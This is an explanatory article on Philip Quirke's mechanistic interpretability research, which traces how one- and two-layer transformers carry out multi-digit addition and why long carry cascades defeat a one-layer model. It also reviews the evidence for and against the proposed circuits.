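# Philip Quirke's research on how transformers do arithmetic

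## Who Philip Quirke is and why addition is hard for a transformer

Philip Quirke is an AI safety researcher whose best-known work explains how small neural networks add and subtract whole numbers. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine and alter a trained network's internal parts to work out which computations it performs. The networks he studies are transformers, the design that also underlies large language models, but they have only one to four layers and do only arithmetic.

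Quirke came to AI research from IT. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has a profile page, *Philip Quirke*, that lists earlier work as a software architect and developer, an analyst and an Agile coach (someone who trains teams to build software in short cycles), including managing teams of up to 30 people. Quirke entered the field through a 2023 weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, which uses such events to find technical talent and then supports some participants through longer research fellowships. In a fundraising post with figures up to November 2025, Apart said Quirke had started with "zero AI experience" and gone on to produce five papers and secure $90,000 in grants. Quirke also worked as a research project manager at FAR.AI and co-wrote *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which found that a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban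 plans better when it gets extra computing steps before its first move. Apart says Quirke was later research lead at the company Martian, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 paper that Quirke co-wrote, still lists that affiliation.

### What a transformer does with a sum

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which in a large language model are often words or pieces of words. In Quirke's models, each digit, plus sign and equals sign is its own token, so 54321+77779=132100 is 18 tokens. The papers number digits from the right, so the first number's digits are D4 to D0, the second's are D'4 to D'0, and the answer's are A5 to A0. The answer has a sixth digit because two 5-digit numbers can add up to 100,000 or more, and A5 is 0 when the sum is smaller.

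The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then rework. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token position to another. For instance, a head can bring the digits D3 and D'3 to the position of the equals sign. The layer's other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately. To add a pair of digits, the model therefore needs attention heads to bring the two digits together before an MLP can process the pair.

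At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, based only on the tokens so far. At the equals sign, it predicts A5. It then runs again with that digit added to the input and predicts A4, and so on down to A0.

Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. For one digit the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct digit. Guessing blindly among ten digits gives a loss of about 2.3, while a probability of 50% gives 0.69 and 99% gives 0.01. A loss curve plots the loss over the course of training, and a researcher can draw a separate curve for each answer digit. Quirke's research started from a set of curves like these.

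To find the mechanisms behind the curves, researchers intervene on nodes. A node is one attention head or MLP layer at one token position, and a group of nodes that together carry out an identifiable computation is a circuit. Ablation replaces a node's output with zero, or with its average over many questions, to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching replaces it with the node's output from another question. Suppose a node is thought to record whether the hundreds digits produce a carry, as they do in 22222+44944 but not in 22222+44444. Researchers can copy the node's output from the first question into the second. If the guess is right, the model should answer 67666 instead of 66666. Ablation can show that a node matters, while a patch that changes only the digit researchers expected to change is evidence about what information the node holds.

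### The leading digit comes first

To add 55555 and 44445 on paper, people start at the right, where 5 and 5 make 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 5, 4 and the carried 1 also make 10, and the same happens in the remaining three columns. The last carry becomes the leading 1 of 100000, which the model has to write first.

If the last digit of the question is changed to make it 55555 + 44444, the answer becomes 099999, and all six digits are different. Every digit of the answer depends on the units pair, which is farthest from the digit that the model must produce first. A carry that passes through digit pairs summing to 9 is called a carry cascade.

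All ten digits are already in the row when the model reaches the equals sign, so it has the information it needs. But in the school method, each step of the cascade depends on the one before, and the model has to work out A5 in one forward pass, a single run through a fixed stack of layers, without writing down the units first. Quirke and Barez (2023) write of the school method in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* that the model "can't use the human process".

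Most sums are much easier than this. If the ten-thousands digits sum to 10 or more, A5 is 1, and if they sum to 8 or less, A5 is 0, whatever the other digits are. Each case covers 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and only the remaining 10 pairs sum to 9. A carry runs all the way from the units to the front only if the units pair sums to 10 or more and the four higher pairs each sum to 9. That happens in 450,000 of the 10 billion possible questions, or 45 in a million. The hardest sums are therefore very rare in random training data, so a model can reach a very low average loss while still getting them wrong.

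One way to avoid the problem is to write numbers with the units digit first. Other researchers have reached near-perfect accuracy this way, according to *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024). Quirke and co-authors kept the ordinary digit order, which is how arithmetic appears in text and how language models have to produce it.

### Why study a task this simple

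Nobody knows the correct algorithm for most of what neural networks do. If a researcher proposes a circuit for recognising sarcasm, for example, there is no known algorithm to compare it with, and the circuit may be a plausible-looking artefact. With addition, anyone can compute the right output for any input, and it is clear in advance which inputs are hard. Quirke and colleagues argue that this makes it possible to design tests that a proposed mechanism could fail. They caution that even when one exact algorithm is known, a trained network may have learned a different but equally valid one.

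The size of the problem also rules out memorisation as an explanation for high accuracy, though it doesn't show what the model does instead. Five-digit addition has 10 billion distinct questions and about 200,000 possible answers. Quirke and Barez trained their model on 1.8 million questions, roughly one in every 5,500, and it still predicted answers with low loss, so it cannot have been looking them up. The later models have about 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far too few to store 10 billion answers, and they get new questions at every training step.

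### The hackathon hypothesis

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and colleagues had trained a one-layer transformer on 5-digit addition as a side example in a study of grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and rather abruptly, starts to get unseen ones right. The addition model showed this clearly when trained on just 700 sums. When they split the loss by answer digit, they found that each digit's loss dropped suddenly at a different point in training. The order of the drops changed from run to run, although "token 0" and "token 1" tended to come first, and 15-digit addition showed 16 drops. They published the curves without explaining why the digits differed.

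Quirke's hackathon paper, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), offered an explanation and introduced it with a jigsaw analogy. Sixty people stand around a table, each holding one piece of a 60-piece puzzle the right way round. Nobody has seen the picture and nobody is in charge. Each person may put a piece down only when certain where it goes. The four people with corner pieces can go at once. Next come the eight whose edge pieces touch a corner, then eight more with edge pieces along with the four whose inner pieces are diagonal to the corners, and the puzzle fills in towards the middle. The pieces go down in an orderly sequence that no one planned, because some can't be placed until others have been. The people stand for neurons, the individual units of the network, and each round stands for a stretch of training. The analogy is about the order in which a network learns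 its skills, not the order in which it uses them on a given sum.

For addition, Quirke proposed three base tasks, which don't depend on other tasks, and two compound tasks, which are useless until the network has learned the base tasks they use. Quirke and Barez renamed all five but kept the same or similar definitions.

| Task | What it computes | Predicted gain in a digit's accuracy | Later name |
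|---|---|---|---|
| BaseAdd | The sum of one digit pair, ignoring carries: 7 + 9 gives 6 | 50% | Base add (BA, then SA) |
| ForceCarry | Whether the pair sums to 10 or more: yes for 5 + 5, no for 4 + 5 | None by itself | Simple carry (MC1, then SC) |
| Sum9 | Whether the pair sums to exactly 9: yes for 4 + 5, no for 3 + 4 | None by itself | MS9 |
| UseForceCarry | Adds 1 to a column if the column to its right forces a carry | 45% | UC1 |
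| UseSum9 | Passes a carry on through a column that sums to 9 | 5% | US9 |

One of Quirke's examples, 00550 + 00450, needs all five. BaseAdd alone gives 000900. The tens digits, 5 and 5, force a carry, so UseForceCarry adds 1 to the hundreds column, which turns the 9 into 0 and the answer into 000000. The hundreds digits, 5 and 4, sum to 9, so UseSum9 passes the carry on to the thousands column, giving the correct answer, 001000.

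Counting digit pairs supports the predicted gains. BaseAdd alone gets a digit right whenever no carry arrives from the right. With random digits, a pair forces a carry 45% of the time and sums to 9 another 10% of the time. If *c* is the chance that a carry arrives at one column, the chance that one arrives at the next is 0.45 + 0.1*c*. This chance is 45% for the tens column, 49.5% for the hundreds and very nearly 50% for every column after that. UseForceCarry corrects 45 percentage points of these errors in each column, and UseSum9 corrects the remaining 4.5 to 5 points from the hundreds column onward. Only the tens column departs from Quirke's round figures. BaseAdd is already right there 55% of the time, and UseSum9 has no chain to complete because no carry can reach the units.

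Quirke attributes the unstable order of the drops to the fact that three tasks improve accuracy and a network could discover them in any order. But his explanation also requires some order, with BaseAdd likely to come first and the higher columns learned after the lower ones. A theory that allows both can fit many different curves. Quirke recognized this gap and noted that the point needed more investigation, including whether the order of discovery could differ from digit to digit.

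The 16 drops in 15-digit addition are weaker evidence than they look. Quirke counted one drop for BaseAdd, which the model learns in all columns at about the same time, and 15 for UseForceCarry as it spreads from column to column. But a 15-digit sum has 16 answer digits, so one drop per digit would also give 16.

It is also unclear which digit "token 0" refers to. Quirke took it to be the units digit, which should be easy because it needs only BaseAdd. But if the tokens are numbered in the order the model outputs them, token 0 is the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1, and its early drop needs a different explanation. The model that Quirke and Barez trained later learned the leading digit much faster than the others.

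Quirke derived the five tasks by thinking about addition, without looking inside the model, and claimed "without proof" that any other set of tasks would be fundamentally equivalent. The work rests on this assumption, but a network in training could learn a different method. Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that used trigonometry to do a related kind of addition.

Quirke set out a way to find the neurons behind ForceCarry and check their role. The first step is to give the model sums in which every pair of digits carries, such as 33333 + 88888, and note which neurons respond most strongly. The second is to narrow the search with sums such as 22222 + 44944, where only the hundreds digits carry. The last is to set those neurons to zero and run the same sums again to see whether the carry disappears. He described similar methods for Sum9, using sums like 12345 + 87654 in which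 every pair makes 9, and for UseSum9. The first step would not prove much, since a neuron might respond to 33333 + 88888 just because it reacts to 3s and 8s, so the main evidence would come from setting the neurons to zero.

Quirke had not run any of these experiments, because, he said, he was short of time and knew too little about neural network analysis and TransformerLens, the software used for it. The paper's "results" section (the quotation marks are Quirke's) contains only the hypothesis and the list of experiments still to do.

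## The one-layer model that adds but fails on long carries

After the hackathon, Quirke worked with Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford to train an addition model and study its internal workings. They released their results in October 2023 and published them at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2024. The model has one layer and three attention heads. They trained it on 1.8 million sums (1.5 million, according to an appendix), including extra examples of carry cascades. By the end of training, the average loss per digit was about 0.009, which corresponds to giving the correct digit a probability of 99%.

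The training curves supported one part of the hackathon hypothesis, that the model learns base add before it learns to use carries. Quirke and Barez grouped the questions by the skills they require and plotted the loss for each group. In the middle digits, the loss fell faster on sums that need only base add than on sums that also need a carry from the next column.

### The double staircase

An attention pattern is a grid that shows which tokens a head reads from at each token position. In this model, starting at the equals sign, each head reads a matching pair of digits, such as D3 and D'3, and moves one pair to the right at each new position. This makes two staircases on the grid, one through each number, which Quirke and Barez call a "double staircase". The heads are one step apart, so together they cover three neighbouring pairs at each position. For example, they read pairs 3, 2 and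 1 when the model outputs A3, and pairs 2, 1 and 0 when it outputs A2.

Quirke and Barez also ablated the model one position at a time. The loss stayed at 0.070 when they ablated the final answer digit or any of the 11 positions before the equals sign, but it rose to 0.32–1.18 for the 6 positions in between. They concluded that the model does the whole sum in 6 of its 18 positions and works out each digit one step before that digit appears in the sequence.

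However, the architecture guarantees this result. The heads of a one-layer model read only the tokens and their positions, so if the model computed a carry before the question ended, that carry could never reach an answer digit. Quirke and Barez describe an earlier start as feasible and suggest that a compact algorithm may be easier to train, but starting earlier would not help without a second layer. The staircase is more informative because the architecture doesn't determine which pairs the heads read.

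### How the model works out a middle digit

Take A3 in 13472 + 24581 = 038053. According to Quirke and Barez, each head supplies one fact about one pair of digits:

| Head | Pair it reads | What it supplies | Result here | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | D3 and D'3 (3 + 4) | Base add | 7 | 10 |
| Second | D2 and D'2 (4 + 5) | Whether the pair carries, sums to 9 or does neither | Sums to 9 | 3 |
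| First | D1 and D'1 (7 + 8) | Whether the pair carries | Carries | 2 |

The MLP then combines the three results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. The rule behind the 60 answers is

A3 = (D3 + D'3 + *c*) mod 10,

where *c* is 1 if the second head's pair carries, or if that pair sums to 9 and the first head's pair carries. Otherwise *c* is 0. In the example, 4 + 5 makes 9 and 7 + 8 carries, so *c* is 1 and A3 is 8.

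The same rule gives A2, and in a 15-digit model it gives 12 of the 16 answer digits. A1 and A0 have fewer digit pairs to their right, so they need only part of the rule.

### Why 445 + 555 comes out as 0000

The paper includes pseudocode for this algorithm, which correctly computes 45 + 55 = 100. For the hundreds digit, both numbers have 0, but the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits produce a carry, so the output is 1. The tens digit is 9 plus the carry from the units, which gives 0, and the units digit is also 0.

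With one more column of the same kind, the algorithm fails. This is what it does with 445 + 555, after padding both numbers with a leading zero:

| Digit | Its own pair | Next pair to the right | The pair after that | Output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9, no carry | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10, carry | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10, carry | none | 0 | 0 |
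| A0 | 5 + 5 = 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Only A3 is wrong. The carry starts in the units pair, three places to the right of A3, but the rule checks only two places to the right. Extending it to three would fix this sum but not 4445 + 5555. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), which adopts the base-add and carry sub-tasks, states that a transformer needs to use three digit pairs to calculate a digit accurately, but calculating A3 in 445 + 555 requires four.

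In the 2026 version of their later paper, Quirke and colleagues describe the one-layer model more simply, as using only base add and simple carry. They report that it answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. Base add and simple carry give 0901 because the tens pair sums to 9 and doesn't carry by itself, so the hundreds digit stays at 9. The 2023 pseudocode gives 0001 because it passes a carry through a single 9. The two accounts also disagree about 45 + 55. Base add and simple carry would give 000, but Quirke and Barez found that their model had low loss on sums like this one.

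An error count in the 2026 paper fits the 2023 description much better than the simpler account, in which the model has only base add and simple carry. Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer, three-head model again and tested it on a million questions, of which it got 12,621 wrong. Under the 2023 description, the model fails when a digit pair that carries has two pairs summing to 9 immediately to its left. The chance of this is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%, and the pattern can start in three places in a 5-digit sum, only one of which can occur in a given sum. That predicts 13,500 errors per million random sums, close to the actual figure. Under the simpler account, one pair summing to 9 immediately to the left of a carrying pair would cause an error, and about 174,000 sums per million contain this pattern. If the test questions included extra cascades, the simpler account would predict even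 more errors. The match between the 2023 prediction and the total doesn't show that the errors fell on the predicted sums.

Quirke and Barez blame the failure partly on the model's left-to-right method. They also assume that such a small model lacks the capacity to handle both ordinary carries and cascades, and so favours the common case. Quirke and colleagues later tried to fix the failure without adding a layer. Adding more cascades to the training data made training faster but didn't lower the loss. Using four or five heads didn't help, although five heads could have read all five pairs. Replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", to give the model more steps before its first answer digit, didn't help either. Extra steps can't help a one-layer model because later positions can't read their results. The smallest model that lowered the loss significantly had two layers and three heads.

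Independent work also suggests that the failure comes from having too few layers. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained one-layer models on 3-digit sums, and they also fell short of perfect accuracy. These models produced all their answer digits at once, so the order of output can't explain the shortfall. Kruthoff's two-layer models added perfectly, and their internal representations separated sums that needed a carried 1 from sums that didn't, which never happened in the one-layer models.

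### What the experiments tested

The best evidence for the division of labour concerns base add. On questions without carries, ablating the third head raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7, worse than the 2.3 of random guessing. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. An appendix gives somewhat different figures (4.712 for the important head, 0.016 and 0.062 for the others) but shows the same pattern.

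This test reveals little about what the other two heads do, since a head that handles carries should make no difference to sums without carries. Quirke and Barez also found that, across questions in general, ablating the second head does more damage than ablating the first. This fits their account, because a carry from the next column changes the answer far more often than a carry from two columns away. But this result shows only how much each head matters, and they did not use activation patching to check what information the heads pass on.

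They acknowledge that they haven't proved the 60-case lookup. The MLP is large enough to store 60 answers, but the proposal also assumes that the attention heads output finished results, such as "carries" or "sums to 9". Kruthoff's one-layer models suggest that the heads do something simpler. In those models, attention only added the internal representations of the two digits, so 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 still had different representations and the rest of the model had to treat them as the same sum.

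Quirke and Barez also didn't work out how the model produces the two leading digits, A5 and A4, which it learns faster than the others. They assume it uses some extra attention at the equals sign. This method probably doesn't solve long cascades, because if the retrained model got A5 and A4 right every time and followed the rule elsewhere, it would make about 4,500 errors per million instead of 12,621.

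Some of the reported losses don't fit the account well. A1 should be one of the easiest digits, since it depends only on the tens and units pairs and never involves a cascade, yet it has the highest final loss of any digit, 0.046, compared with 0.003 for A3. In a breakdown by question type, questions with a pair summing to 9 have a lower loss than questions without carries. Quirke and Barez call that breakdown uninformative because the question types differ so much in frequency.

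The clean split into three roles also depends partly on the number of heads. Models with two, three or four heads all learned addition, and Quirke and Barez chose three because the attention pattern was easiest to interpret. With two heads, a single head attended to several digit pairs, and with four, two of the heads had the same staircase attention pattern.

### Addition on a circle

Before this work, Nanda, Chan and colleagues had found a very different method in a one-layer transformer, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their model adds modulo 113, so the numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

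The model places each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/113 and represents it by the sine and cosine of that angle. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so it has five circles with the numbers in a different order on each. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, using the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines. It then scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is the correct answer. On any one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well, but only the correct answer scores high on all five, so it has the highest total when the model sums the scores.

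Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablating individual frequencies, each of which corresponds to one value of *k*. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. This evidence is much more specific than the evidence for the digit model. Quirke and Barez identified the head that base add depends on, but they didn't show how the model gets from two digits to their sum.

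The tasks differ in ways that matter for the method. In modular addition, each number, including the answer, is a single token, so there are no digits or carries. The digit model has to produce six tokens that depend on one another through carries.

The training data also differ. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113, repeating the same pairs 40,000 times. Their model grokked, meaning it memorised the pairs before it generalised. Quirke and Barez drew new sums at every step, so memorising them would have helped little, although they tentatively call the first phase of their model's training "memorisation" too.

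Quirke and Barez trained a second one-layer model with a different random seed and optimiser and found the same strengths and weaknesses. They concluded that transformers converge on a consistent algorithm for addition. Two models are weak evidence for that, and these results don't rule out other solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition just by changing the training settings.

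### Looking for circles in digit-by-digit addition

The two accounts could both be true of the same model. Base add is addition modulo 10, so 7 + 9 gives 6 just as 100 + 50 gives 37 modulo 113. "Base add" describes what the model computes, and a rotation around a circle of ten digits would be one way to compute it. But the circle couldn't determine the carries, because 3 + 4 and 8 + 9 both give 7 and only 8 + 9 carries. The model would also need to track the size of the sum.

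Kruthoff found a structure of this kind in a two-layer model trained on 3-digit sums. At one point in the model, the values of the tens digit form a pentagon, with 0 and 5 at one corner, 1 and 6 at the next, and so on. For sums that carry a 1 into the tens column, the pentagon is rotated by one corner, which corresponds to adding 1. A separate direction encodes whether there is a carry and whether the digit is 5 or more. Plots of the model's activations show this circular pattern, but they don't show that the model uses it.

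Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, offer a reason to expect such patterns. They trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, with up to three digits per token. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, which is base add on a larger scale, plus any carry. With both training methods they tried, the models' number tokens became easy to sort by their value modulo 2, 5 and 10. When each whole number fitted into one token, sums no longer wrapped around, and the patterns varied from run to run and were rarely related to these values.

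However, a GPT-2-XL model trained from scratch on addition did not use circular patterns, according to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). Such patterns are also easy to over-interpret. Fu and colleagues show that a network's number tokens can have strong repeating patterns even when a simple classifier can't recover the numbers' values modulo 10 from them.

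Quirke and Barez didn't report looking for circles in their one-layer model. The most direct test would be to use Nanda and colleagues' method, removing the circular components of the digits and checking whether base add fails.

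## The deeper models that handle every carry

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) next set out to build a model that gets long carries right and to explain how it does so. Their paper has had three titles. It was released in February 2024 as *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, and became *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* in February 2025 and *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* in October 2025. The October 2025 version covered 49 models. A 2026 revision covers 46, and its figures are the current ones. The 2024 version called its addition models trustworthy by a strict standard. The 2026 revision reports a test of a central step in the algorithm and states that earlier work had not confirmed that step.

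### Three labels for a pair of digits

The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez loses a carry that has to pass through more than one 9. The deeper models avoid this, according to the paper, by giving each digit pair one of three labels, called its three-way carry (ST; the 2024 text calls it TriCase):

- 1 if the pair sums to 10 or more, so it certainly carries
- 0 if it sums to 8 or less, so it certainly doesn't
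- U, for uncertain, if it sums to exactly 9, so it carries only if a carry arrives from the right

The units pair is never uncertain, because no carry can reach it. A units sum of 9 therefore gets the label 0.

The third label, U, is useful because the model reads from left to right. At the token D'2, it has both hundreds digits but hasn't yet reached D'1 or D'0. If the hundreds digits sum to 9, the model can't yet determine whether they carry. U marks the carry as undecided until the model reads the remaining digits.

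A rule called TriAdd then combines the labels. If a pair's own label is 1 or 0, TriAdd keeps it. If the label is U, TriAdd replaces it with the result from the column to the right. Applied from the units upwards, this gives the resolved carry (SV), the true carry out of each column:

SV0 = ST0, and SV*n* = TriAdd(ST*n*, SV*n*−1) for every higher column.

Each answer digit is the base add of its own pair plus the resolved carry from the column to its right, modulo 10. The leading digit is just the resolved carry out of the highest pair. For 555 + 448, the labels work out as follows:

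| Column | Sum of the pair | Three-way carry | Resolved carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 8 = 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 = 9 | U | 1, copied from the units |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | U | 1, copied from the tens |

A3 is the resolved carry out of the hundreds, which is 1. A2 is 9 plus the carry out of the tens, and A1 is 9 plus the carry out of the units. Both sums are 10, so both digits are 0. A0 is 13 modulo 10, or 3, so the answer is 1003. If the 8 becomes a 4, the units label changes to 0, both uncertain columns copy that 0, and the answer is 0999.

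A certain label overrides everything to its right, so a column's resolved carry equals the label of the first certain pair found by starting at that column and moving right. In 555 + 448, that is the units pair for all three columns. A model that could look up this label directly would not have to pass the carry along one column at a time.

### Why the models needed a second layer

Labelling a pair of digits takes at least one attention head to bring the digits together and an MLP to classify them. Moving the finished label to a different position takes another attention head in a later layer, which a one-layer model doesn't have. A two-layer model can label the pairs in its first layer and collect the labels in its second.

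Quirke and colleagues wanted the smallest accurate model because they expected it to be the easiest to understand. In their tests, an accurate model needed a second layer, but two layers with two heads each didn't lower the loss significantly, so they settled on two layers with three heads. A 5-digit model of that shape reached a loss of about 0.000000023, compared with 0.094 for their retrained one-layer model.

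These tests show what one training set-up produced, and other people have since built adders far smaller than Quirke's models, which have about 10 million parameters. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 unseen sums. It grew out of an experiment in which two AI coding agents got the same prompt, and Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Entrants soon got well below 1,000 parameters. Zarechnev (2026), in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, started from another entrant's single-layer design and, with help from Claude, trained a 57-parameter model that adds 10-digit numbers perfectly.

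So a transformer doesn't always need a second layer to learn addition. But the two setups aren't directly comparable, because the challenge encourages entrants to experiment with the data format. For example, the Codex solution reversed the digits, which avoids the main difficulty Quirke's models face.

Another entry keeps the ordinary digit order and uses no carries. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a model whose author set its parameters by hand, 36 of them by one count. Its attention weights each digit by its place value, which adds up the total as a single quantity. At each step the model outputs the largest digit that fits into what remains of the total, as a cashier pays out 1,003 by starting with the thousand. This requires numbers with at least 11 decimal digits of precision, while the usual 32-bit format has about 7. The author doubts that training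 could find this solution, but the model is still a counterexample to the assumption in Quirke's hackathon paper that any other set of tasks would be fundamentally equivalent to base add and the carry tasks.

The challenge also requires much lower accuracy than Quirke does. A 10-digit adder that could pass a carry through two 9s but not three would get only about 0.3% of random sums wrong, so it would meet the challenge's 99% threshold.

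### Putting rare sums into the training data

A second layer lets the model learn long cascades, but the training data must also contain them. Quirke and colleagues changed their data generator to produce known edge cases more often, such as 44445 + 55555 and 1234 + 8769. They also wrote test questions by hand to cover every edge case and kept those questions out of training.

The need for this grows quickly with the number of digits. A 5-digit training run of 30,000 steps, at 64 questions per step, covers about 1.9 million questions. With random sampling, about 86 of them would be full-length cascades. In a 10-digit sum, a carry travels from the units to the front only if the units pair carries and the other nine pairs each sum to 9, which happens about once in 2.2 billion questions. A run of 40,000 steps would most likely contain no such questions, so training would not penalise a model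 for getting them wrong.

The 2024 paper understates this rarity. It sorts questions by how far a carry has to cascade. It gives a frequency of about 2% for the hardest 5-digit class, with 11111 + 88889 as the example, and about 3 in 10,000 for the hardest 10-digit class. These figures match the chance that every digit pair sums to 10 or more by itself (0.45 multiplied by itself five or ten times). Such questions are much easier because no carry has to pass through a pair that sums to 9. True full-length cascades are more than 400 times rarer than the paper's figure in 5-digit questions, and some 750,000 times rarer in 10-digit ones, which strengthens the case for enriched data.

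Work on the tiny adders supports the same conclusion. Zarechnev found that with ordinary training, only about 10% of random seeds (the numbers that set a model's starting parameters) led to a working model. All seeds did when training began with a high share of carry-heavy sums and gradually reduced it.

### The known-good standard

Quirke and colleagues introduced the term "known-good" for a model that meets three conditions:

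1. Researchers understand the model's algorithm and the circuits that carry it out.
2. They have identified and tested all possible edge cases. As a rule of thumb, the model should answer a million questions without an error.
3. The model has no known failure modes.

The third condition depends on how hard anyone has looked. The million-question rule works reasonably well for 5-digit sums, where a million random questions include about 45 full-length cascades. For 10-digit sums they would almost certainly include none, so the test means little unless edge cases are deliberately added. The first condition is the hardest to meet, and it separates the standard from an ordinary accuracy test.

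The first version of the paper declared a 5-digit addition model known-good. A 6-digit model had also answered a million questions correctly, but the paper did not declare it known-good because the authors had not yet tested its resolved carries. A later version declared 5-, 6- and 10-digit addition models known-good.

The authors reached their account of the algorithm on the third attempt. They first supposed that the model used the one-layer model's tasks with longer chains of conditions, in which A5 is 1 if the highest pair carries, or if it sums to 9 and the next pair carries, and so on down to the units. They dropped this idea because the model seemed to have too few useful nodes before its first answer digit to work through all the conditions. They then proposed that it stored each pair's full sum, from 0 to 18, and worked out every answer digit by the time it reached the equals sign.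 They found this elegant, but experiments showed that the model still worked out base add one digit at a time while writing the answer. As they point out, training does not reward a model for finishing early, since it only has to get A5 right at the equals sign.

The third account assigns each step to particular nodes. For one 5-digit model, in the present terms, the map looks like this:

| Token at that position | What the model computes there | Next output |
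|---|---|---|
| D'2 | Three-way carry of the hundreds | none |
| D'1 | Three-way carry of the tens | none |
| D'0 | Resolved carry out of the tens | none |
| = | Three-way carries of the two highest pairs, then the resolved carry out of the highest | A5 |
| A5 | Base add of pair 4, resolved carry out of pair 3 | A4 |
| A4 | Base add of pair 3, resolved carry out of pair 2 | A3 |
| A3 | Base add of pair 2, resolved carry out of pair 1 | A2 |
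| A2 | Base add of pair 1, carry out of the units | A1 |
| A1 | Base add of the units | A0 |

Several kinds of evidence support parts of the map. Ablation showed that the model relies on 36 nodes at these nine positions and revealed which answer digits each node affects. Quirke and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which compresses a node's output into a few numbers for plotting. For several heads, the plotted questions fell into three clusters that matched the three labels. Two heads that read the units pair gave only two clusters. The team left open whether those heads had two states or three, but the algorithm predicts two, since the units pair can't be uncertain.

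They also wrote the algorithm as a Python program, which did a million additions without an error. This shows that the algorithm is correct, but not that the model uses it.

The evidence was weakest for the combining step. According to the map, one head at the equals sign helps to combine the labels of four pairs into the resolved carry out of pair 3. But when the researchers patched that head, they found only that it responds to the digits D3 and D'3 and supplies a carry for A5. This is evidence for a label on one pair, not for the combination of four. They came closest to testing a combination at the position that outputs A2. There, the model recalculates the tens carry from the tens digits and uses the result stored at D'0 only when it differs from the recalculated carry, which happens when the tens sum to 9 and the units carry. The researchers suggest that the model learned the simple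 carry first and added the correction later.

The published map also can't be right as printed. It places the combining step partly in first-layer heads, which can't access labels that the model computed at earlier positions. Only second-layer heads can, yet the paper reports that this model uses no second-layer heads. At least one must matter, because ablating a first-layer head at D'0 damages A5, A4, A3 and A2, which the model outputs at later positions, and only a second-layer head could carry the first head's output to those positions. Ablating heads one at a time could have missed this if two second-layer heads carried the same information, since either could make up for the loss of the other.

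### What the 2026 revision tested

The 2026 revision loosens the accuracy standard slightly, from no errors to fewer than 10 per million questions. Of its 46 models, 29 meet this standard. Of these, 27 do addition, either alone or with subtraction, and Quirke and colleagues report that all 27 share one set of sub-tasks.

The models differ in which heads perform each sub-task, when they perform it, and how much redundancy there is. In the 2024 paper, for example, some models used two heads per digit for base add and others used one, and some left out the simple carry because the three-way carry already contains that information.

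The agreement among 27 models is much better evidence of a common solution than the two one-layer models were. However, the researchers used automated tests to search for sub-tasks they had defined in advance. Such a search can establish that a model contains the expected parts, but it can miss a computation that nobody thought to define.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether their proposed circuit was missing anything important by keeping only its nodes and removing the rest. They used a 5-digit model with 152 nodes, eight at each of 19 token positions. Keeping the circuit's 48 nodes retained 94% of the model's accuracy, or 62% under a harsher version of the test. Keeping 48 nodes chosen at random retained 0%.

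The random baseline is easy to beat. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so losing one essential node can ruin nearly all the answers, and a random third of the nodes will almost always leave out some essential ones. Comparing the circuit with the full model is more telling. The full model makes fewer than 10 errors per million, so it is right more than 99.999% of the time, and 0.94 is far below that. The 48 nodes are enough to get most answers right, but the proposed circuit doesn't yet explain the near-perfect accuracy that made the deeper models worth studying.

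The revision's most important addition is the patching test of the resolved carry. Such a test can distinguish a node that holds the resolved carry from one that holds only the label of a digit pair. For example, suppose a node supplies the carry into the hundreds column in 555 + 444 and 555 + 448, which differ only in the units digit. If the node holds only the label of the tens pair, which is U in both sums, copying its output from the second sum into the first should change nothing. If it holds the resolved carry, the copy should change the hundreds digit from 9 to 0.

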